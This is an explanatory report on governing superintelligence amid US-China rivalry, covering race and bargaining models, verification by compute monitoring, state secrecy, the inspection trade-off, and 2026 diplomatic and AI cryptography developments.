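# Superintelligence governance under great-power rivalry: how cooperation can become coercive or secretive

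## What international control of superintelligence would involve

International control of superintelligence is any arrangement in which states jointly limit, monitor or run the development of advanced AI. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks. Usage varies, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reserves "AGI" for systems at least as good as the most competent humans.

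The two thresholds may be close together in time. AI that can do AI research could help build its successor, which could do the same work better, and each round could come faster than the last. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. They also report sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

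The worry for governments is that a fast intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals. Analysts disagree about whether nuclear-armed states could be dominated in this way. Some fear that very advanced AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that such schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it confers a lasting lead. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may still be quick to use force in a crisis.

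### Why rivals might want limits they do not trust each other to keep

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues argue against any such race for three reasons. At most one side can win, so each side risks losing. The race could cause a war, because it would speed up the automation of weapons and leave each side unsure of the balance of power. Humans could also lose control of the systems they build, which would harm even the winning side.

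The danger of losing control gives rivals a shared interest, which an ordinary arms race may lack. It does not give them trust. A small calculation shows the difference. Let R be the value to a government of mutual restraint, T the value of racing alone while the other side holds back, W the value of a race that both sides run, and L the value of holding back alone while the other side races. If the government thinks the rival will comply with probability p, restraint is the better choice only when

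p ≥ (W − L) / ((R − T) + (W − L)).

For illustration, let a government value mutual restraint at R = 4, racing alone at T = 3, a race by both sides at W = 1, and restraint while its rival races at L = 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to comply. If a lone racer would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that L falls to −8, the threshold rises to 90%. Both governments may then race even though each still prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome.

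If racing while the other side holds back is worth more than mutual restraint (T > R), only penalties could hold the agreement together, however much the parties trust each other. Much of the dispute over international control is about whether racing alone is worth more. People who expect a racing developer to lose control of its AI think it is worth less, while those who expect the winner to keep control think it is worth more and see a treaty as giving up a prize.

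Verification, which is gathering and judging evidence of whether parties are keeping an agreement, can raise p. Some of it is unilateral monitoring, in which a state watches a rival without its help, for example by satellite or espionage. The rest is cooperative monitoring, in which the rival helps by allowing inspections or declaring data.

Proposals for verifying AI limits usually start from compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI. Inspectors can estimate compute from the number and type of chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the rating of Nvidia's H200, would complete roughly 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of capacity. It would also need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. A model's capabilities are much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't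 be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that present assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. An inspector who has counted the chips can work out the largest training run they allow, but not how good the algorithms are. Because better algorithms get more from the same chips, a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models each year.

### Three kinds of proposal

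Under a verified halt, states would agree to stop training AI beyond some level of compute or capability until they had good reason to think they could control the result. They would declare their large chip clusters and accept monitoring of them. They would also have to decide in advance how to respond if a great power broke the rules.

A joint AGI project would replace competing national efforts with a single programme that several states own or govern. Its members would share the costs, the safety work and, in principle, the benefits. Most of the difficulty is in deciding who controls the finished system.

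Deterrence by threatened sabotage needs no treaty. In its best-known form, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that detects a rival's bid for AI dominance threatens to disable the project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. This stretches the meaning of "international control", but its advocates hope it would similarly keep states from seeking dominance, because each would expect the others to stop it.

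The three can overlap. A halt needs some threat to enforce it, and a joint project would be pointless if its members also ran secret national projects.

### Who could suffer coercion, and what could stay secret

An agreement on AI could coerce a rival, third states or a state's own population. A party is coerced when it accepts an agreement because others have made refusal worse for it, not because it prefers the agreement to the earlier situation. A government that signs a halt to avoid an attack on its data centres has therefore been coerced, even if the text treats both parties alike. Two leading powers could also coerce third states by agreeing to hold everyone else below a level that they have already passed. Within a state, the population could be coerced because rules about who may own chips or train models require monitoring of people who might break them.

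Secrecy can also take three forms. States may hide their AI projects from each other. They may accept inspections but keep the resulting data from the public, other members or even most of their own officials, because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful in a conflict. And they may hide the terms of the agreement from outsiders.

Each of these harms counts against an agreement only if the agreement would make it worse than rivalry without one would. Rivalry is already coercive. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. No treaty on AI required this. A future treaty that capped Chinese compute would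 therefore have to be compared with the caps that the United States already tries to impose alone. The comparison also includes the harms that an agreement might prevent, above all war and loss of control, and its result can differ for different people. For example, a deal that made both great powers safer could leave a third state worse off.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have a dialogue and a promised warning channel, but no agreement to limit, inspect or jointly build superintelligence.

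The channel began as an American proposal. As Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry later described those trade talks as the occasion of the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of what he and President Donald Trump had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) put AI seventh, one place above the lease of two giant pandas to an Atlanta zoo. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence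 dialogue and incident channel*, quoted the White House fact sheet. The two versions nearly match:

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
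| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the American title does not mean that the two powers are negotiating about superintelligence in the sense defined above. A serious accident with an ordinary commercial model could count as an "SI incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to adopt the term. Chinese official texts have not adopted it. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the leaders' next meeting, used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump and the ordinary word for artificial intelligence when paraphrasing Xi.

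Nobody outside the two governments can yet say how the channel would work. The fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Outsiders cannot tell whether these details are secret or officials have not settled them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the September summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

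Expectations for November were higher. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing advanced models, alongside the direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

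His wording left the scope of that promise unclear. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower class. The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or a session of the dialogue, and the action plan it mentions is for the relationship between the two countries as a whole.

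So it is unclear whether officials held the promised November round as a separate meeting. On the public record, the two sides did reach an understanding that month about human involvement, which one side has described in some detail and the other only in general terms. It has no published text and no stated means of verification. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, by Bessent's account. It would also be much harder for a rival to check, since a human can approve a machine's recommendation in a second without thinking. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

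### What the two governments say about global control

The United States officially rejects centralised international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert such control. After the Washington summit a year later, Stan reported, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue with China but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This position leaves room for bilateral deals but is hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate or a jointly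 governed AGI project.

China's government says it wants international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported United Nations discussions about a new international body to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its seat. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity, and that states should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

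That reply is both a principle and a complaint about American policy, since a country facing chip restrictions has an obvious interest in rules against exclusion. China's proposals of 2023 and 2025 also emphasised wider access to AI, especially for developing countries, and neither capped compute nor gave foreign inspectors a right to enter Chinese data centres. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing might give up less under an agreement than Washington supposes, but American officials would still need a way to find out whether a secret Chinese project existed.

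## Why rival states hide advanced AI projects

A government could try to calm a rival by publicly disclosing how many chips its AI programme uses, how capable its best model is and how soon it expects a better one. Governments seldom do this, and rivals would have reason to doubt them if they did. James Fearon explained why in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still miss it because each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

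Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. State A has secretly built a capability that gives it a 75% chance of winning. State B doesn't know this and thinks the odds are even. A will accept no less than 65 and B will concede no more than 60, so they fight. If B knew the truth, both would prefer any division that gave A between 65 and 85 to war.

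A state cannot convince a rival that its AI project is strong by announcing it, because a weak state would make the same announcement. Proof would convince the rival, but might also show it how to copy the capability, counter it or destroy it. If proof carried no such risk, strong states would supply it and only weak ones would stay silent. Because of the risk, strong states may also stay silent, so a silent rival may be far ahead, far behind or doing nothing.

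### Five reasons to hide a project

States need the least secrecy when their aim is to protect a lead from theft. A government can publicize its project while hiding the training methods and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model) from foreign intelligence services, which could use them to skip years of work. These secrets are hard to keep. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

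Rivals expect trade secrets, so they learn little from ordinary silence about methods, but they can learn a lot when researchers stop publishing. American physicists began to conceal their work on nuclear fission around 1940, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from the journals, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

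A state that wants to give its rival no warning has to hide how fast its project is moving, and perhaps that the project exists at all. This secrecy is meant to keep the rival's officials from funding a response. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out. A public success encourages officials to fund a response because it proves that the technology is feasible. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. But a rival that already suspects a project may interpret silence as a sign of progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take up atomic research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

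Fear of a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage to stop a state from gaining a capability later, gives it reason to hide where the work is and when it will be finished. The date may matter most. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a rival's estimate of the time to completion predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of a weapons programme does. A rival that cannot estimate the date may assume the worst. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a state that knows its opponent has begun to hide its work might wrongly conclude that a certain data centre is training the most advanced AI yet, and fire missiles at it. Concealment meant to prevent an attack would then have caused one. (Any policy of deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them strengthens this motive to hide.)

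States also hide weakness, from allies as well as rivals. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and secrecy kept others from counting them. He hoped the United States would give up the contest and make concessions. Instead, American officials took Soviet silence about numbers as a sign of strength. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was more than 1,000.

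Finally, a government may hide a project's purpose, cost or dangers from legislators, voters and sometimes its own staff to avoid objections at home. Physicists on the Manhattan Project examined Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and judged it unlikely, but the public had no say in whether to take the risk. By 1945, Soviet intelligence knew more about the project than almost any member of Congress. Secrecy can therefore keep the people entitled to object uninformed even when it fails to keep a project from a foreign rival. A rival that discovers such a project may also infer that legislators and the press will not slow it down.

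### When knowing a rival's capabilities raises the risk

These motives explain why a state would hide. Whether everyone would be safer if it didn't is a separate question, and the answer is less obvious than it seems. The standard starting point is a short model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has these parts:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
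- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

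In this model, a team gains speed by giving up safety. Cutting its safety level s by 0.1 adds 0.1 to its score and, if it wins, raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to the score, so when μ, the weight on skill, is high, skill matters more than recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out what each team would do if no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. They did this for three states of knowledge. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

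| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing about its own chances has little reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones stay careful, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The danger then comes from a close race, and when capabilities vary widely, close races occur more often than races between two weak teams.

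According to the paper's summary, more information increases the danger, but its results are more mixed. With moderate enmity and a narrow range of capability, two teams that know each other's strength are safer than two that know only their own. In that case, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leading team to take every precaution, but only because it knows it has that lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption. In the earlier model the team with the higher score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. They let the chance that a state wins depend on its lead d and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

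chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if decisiveness (m) is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. Decisiveness here concerns only who finishes first, and the model represents a decisive strategic advantage through enmity instead.

When m is low, cutting corners gains states little, so those that can see each other's capabilities are safer than those that can see only their own. When m is high, open knowledge that the race is close is more dangerous. In the case the paper plots, with enmity at 0.9, seeing each other's capabilities changes from the safer condition to the more dangerous one at about m = 6.

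Decisiveness can change during a project. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they invested heavily. AI could follow a similar path. If developers can reliably improve a model by adding compute to a known method, decisiveness is high and it may be dangerous for rivals to know that they are close. If the next advance needs a new idea, decisiveness is low and openness should help.

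The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as one in which secrecy did harm, because the Americans thought they were far behind, and the space race as one in which openness did harm, because the two sides were close. Yet the rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the Soviet long-range missile, and Khrushchev made his boast in the same month as the launch. One could as easily treat the two as a single race, in which the Soviet Union revealed that it had a missile but hid how few it had. South Africa is a clearer case. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but it kept them secret, and no rival started a programme in response.

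The level of hostility between rivals also helps determine whether a laggard that knows it is behind gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up. A wide gap between bitter enemies may make the laggard more reckless because it has less to lose.

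Neither of the two main models lets states attack each other's projects or agree to stop. If attacks are possible, a state that learns its rival is far ahead may attack rather than accept being behind, as the models predict it would. If agreements are possible, states can use information about each other's projects to reward restraint, which the models also leave out. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. *The IAEA Solution* models one such agreement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

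Openness helps to sustain restraint when it provides evidence that a rival has no superintelligence project, but it may weaken restraint when it provides ongoing updates on how close a rival's project is to succeeding. Inspectors would find it hard to provide that evidence without also revealing some information about the rival's progress.

### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman grant these assumptions but argue that anyone who holds them should not want to race.

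If superintelligence is such a large prize, a rival must see the project as a threat to its existence. A rival that can steal the work will keep pace and erase the expensive lead, while one that cannot has reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, but they think its data centres, energy use and supply chains would reveal it. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety. A state that overcame these problems would still have to control the system, and its citizens would have to control the few people in charge of it.

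They conclude that rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race by both, and 0 for restraint while the rival races. Restraint is the better choice, by the formula in the previous section, if the rival is more than 11% likely to comply, so even poor verification would be good enough.

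That figure depends heavily on the payoffs. With lone restraint at −8, as in the previous section, it rises to 53%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, use payoffs that favour restraint even less. After lowering the value of racing alone, they score it at 3, the same as mutual restraint, with 1 for a race by both and 0 for lone restraint. With those payoffs, any doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. They warn against putting much weight on the exact values, and their case rests more on the claims that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

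In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If that government considers Chinese superintelligence at least as bad as losing control, it will build, and it would do the same at any estimate of China's chances above 10%. Even a small suspicion of a hidden project could therefore be enough to make a government build, and secrecy creates such suspicions.

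The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that states want only to survive. A government that wanted dominance would have the strongest reason to race while its rivals were not yet paying attention, which is the case dismissed in the argument.

The paper predicts that a racing state would develop superintelligence in secret, without public input, but also that such a project would be nearly impossible to hide. These claims can both be true if the state can hide what a data centre is used for but not the data centre itself. Foreign satellites can detect the building, but neither they nor the voters who live nearby can see which model is training inside. This weakens the prospects for verification, which the paper bases partly on a superintelligence project looking different from civilian AI. When companies already run enormous data centres for ordinary business, a government could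 do the decisive work inside one of them, and a rival would have to guess which one.

### Is China hiding a race?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing, partly because they saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also noted that China was not talking or behaving like a racer, "at any rate in public". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had earlier listed other signs that no race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them.

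Open-weight releases are the best of this evidence, since a racer gives something up by making them, but they show only what a developer is willing to release. The absence of other signs is less reassuring if a hidden programme would be unlikely to leave them. An analyst who starts out thinking that a secret Chinese programme is 20% likely, and who finds no public traces of one, should lower that estimate to 11% if such a programme would leave traces half the time. If it would leave traces only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to 18%. Both figures are above the 10% at which the government in Katzke and Futerman's example would build.

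Secrecy also makes foreign threats easier to exaggerate. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying about an AI race with China comes from the American technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Outsiders can't check claims about secret projects, so the people who make them run little risk of being proved wrong. For this reason, the false American belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union lasted for years.

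The cautious wording of Rendall and colleagues therefore fits the public record. That record doesn't show a Chinese crash programme but can't rule one out, so an American government that assumed one would be guessing. Secrecy is also an unreliable sign of racing, since American officials were reportedly using it two months later to slow research down.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

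In July 2026, Anthropic published improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, which it had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the attacks in detail and explained that they did not affect any system in use. The companies next found something more dangerous and handled it differently.

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work. The New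 York Times reported that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (as cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December from two official notices that were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) recounts that the NSA warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

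Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They did not name the affected algorithms or mention a pause. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed to a pause. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and denying that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

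Someone who withholds a dangerous finding still tells others that the danger exists and how to protect themselves, and keeps back only the details that would help an attacker. The need for secrecy also ends, in this case once everyone has moved to the new standards. Hiding a programme, by contrast, keeps others from knowing that there is anything to respond to, and whoever hides it may mean to do so for as long as it lasts.

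By this test, the companies were mostly withholding information after 5 December. Users could not tell whether their systems were affected, but they did know what to replace them with. The months before were closer to hiding. The wider practice VandeHei describes is also closer to hiding. He says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the encryption problem was handled smartly. Even if the rules are sensible, citizens cannot object to them without knowing they exist.

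A foreign government would find it harder to tell whether the United States was protecting everyone's encryption or keeping an attack for its own spies. Chinese officials who read the December statements could believe either, because an honest American assurance would sound the same as a false one, as Fearon's account predicts. Neither VandeHei nor the companies mention any use of the warning channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up in September.

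Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against a pause that week. According to Anthropic and OpenAI's summary, she said that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies had an interest in citing her, but their experience supports her point. If two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, a third in another country may do so too. Cryptographers also learn which systems to trust by trying to break them, so a pause would leave defenders knowing less.

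According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials had a different worry, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own. A pause makes sense if rivals could not soon make the discovery themselves and the companies could not protect it. If rivals are close to making it anyway, a pause mostly delays defenders. If the companies can protect their results, restricting access would be enough. Which case applies depends on how advanced Chinese cryptographic research is, and China has the same reasons as the United States to keep that secret.

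## Why inspection both reassures and exposes

A state that has no secret superintelligence project could let its rival's inspectors check, but rivals seldom agree to this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that distrust, the usual explanation, cannot be the whole reason, because a government that suspects cheating should want inspections and one that is keeping its word should welcome them.

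Coe and Vaynman think the difficulty with inspection is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If the trade-off is severe, a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has nothing forbidden to hide, as they argue Iraq did before the 2003 war.

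### How the model works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states repeatedly divide something they both want. One of them, the monitor, wants to keep the other, the arming state, from gaining a new weapon. In each period, the monitor either offers the arming state a share or starts a conflict, which could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these forms of conflict alike because each is costly and preserves the monitor's power.

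If the monitor makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. If it accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public immediately, and the monitor then has to offer more because an armed state would do better in a conflict. If an attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Without inspectors, τ depends on unilateral monitoring. Inspectors raise τ, but what they see may also make conflict better for the monitor and worse for the arming state.

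Without a deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, and the monitor either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arming state excludes inspectors because they would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its attempts to arm, which the monitor fully expects.

Under a deal, the arming state agrees not to arm and the monitor gives it a larger share in return. If the monitor catches it trying, the deal ends. Suppose that the alternative to a deal is conflict, and let S be what the two states save by avoiding it. A deal without inspectors can hold if

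δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (N − U) − k.

Here δ is the weight states give to the next period compared with this one. N is the value of conflict to the arming state once it has the weapon, and U is the value before then. The left side is the reward the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

A deal with inspectors must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the same inequality holds with the higher τ and with conflict values that reflect what the inspectors have seen. The security requirement is that inspections do not make conflict too attractive to the monitor. A monitor that could win more easily would demand a larger share for staying peaceful. Beyond some point, the arming state would do better to expel the inspectors and arm openly than to accept the share left to it.

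Now suppose that inspections reveal whether the arming state is complying but nothing else of military use. That state loses nothing by accepting more inspections, so it can keep accepting them until τ is high enough. A monitor with nearly perfect detection would see cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it risks almost nothing by agreeing. Both states save the costs of arming and conflict, and neither needs to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without a trade-off the two states will always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, and that detection never has to be perfect.

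### A worked example

Let δ be 0.9. A prize worth 1 in every period is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. An attempt to arm lowers the arming state's payoff by 0.2 and succeeds 30% of the time. Conflict is worth 5.5 to the monitor and 3 to the arming state, but 8 to the arming state once it is armed. Without inspectors, the monitor detects a failed attempt half the time.

Even if the monitor kept the peace and offered nothing, the arming state's chance of arming would be worth (0.9 × 0.3 × 8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 5.30 to it. The monitor wants at least the 5.5 it could get from conflict, so peace would have to provide the two states with 10.80 in total. It can provide only 9.46, because repeated attempts to arm are expected to use up 0.2 / 0.37 = 0.54 of the original 10. The monitor therefore attacks and ends up with 5.5, the arming state gets 3, and the remaining 1.5 is lost.

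A deal could save that 1.5. Without inspectors, it would have to satisfy

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 1.5 ≥ 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 3) − 0.2,

which simplifies to 0.405 + 0.945τ ≥ 1.15. Detection would have to be at least 0.79. Since unaided detection is only 0.5, there is no such deal.

Now let inspectors in, and let each unit of added detection transfer g units of conflict value to the monitor. Conflict becomes worth 5.5 + g(τ − 0.5) to the monitor and 3 − g(τ − 0.5) to the arming state. The transparency requirement becomes

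0.405 + 0.945τ ≥ 1.15 + 0.27g(τ − 0.5).

If g is 0.5, detection has to be at least 0.84. The threshold is higher than before because a monitor with better prospects in a conflict keeps more for itself and has less to offer as a reward.

For the security requirement, compare what the arming state gets by staying in the deal with what it gets by leaving. If it expels the inspectors and tries to arm, it can expect 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3) − 0.2 = 3.85. If it stays, it can have at most what remains after the monitor has received its conflict value. It stays only if

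0.9 × [4.5 − g(τ − 0.5)] ≥ 3.85,

so g(τ − 0.5) can be no more than 0.22. If g is 0.5, detection can be at most 0.94. If g is 1, it can be at most 0.72.

| Conflict value transferred per unit of detection (g) | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the arming state can accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | No |

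Deals become impossible once g passes about 0.63. Below that, inspection lowers the arming state's conflict value but still leaves the state better off overall. With g at 0.5 and detection at 0.9, inspectors reduce its conflict value from 3 to 2.8, but the deal gives it about 4.3, more than the 3 it would get if the monitor attacked.

The claim that a deal is always possible without a trade-off depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that periods are short, so an arming state can achieve little before the monitor can respond. If the chance of success in each period rose from 0.3 to 0.4 in this example, even certain detection would not sustain the deal, because the temptation to cheat would be 1.6 and the lost reward only 1.35. A fast intelligence explosion could have the same effect, since the project could succeed before anyone could stop it, even with perfect monitoring.

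When both states can arm, each must also be able to tolerate inspection. A severe trade-off for either one rules out a mutual deal.

### What past negotiations show

The great powers limited large warships between the world wars but failed to limit armies and air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties capped the size, total tonnage and guns of these ships but provided for no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could report it long before it sailed. The British Admiralty accepted that small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed, but thought they would matter little.

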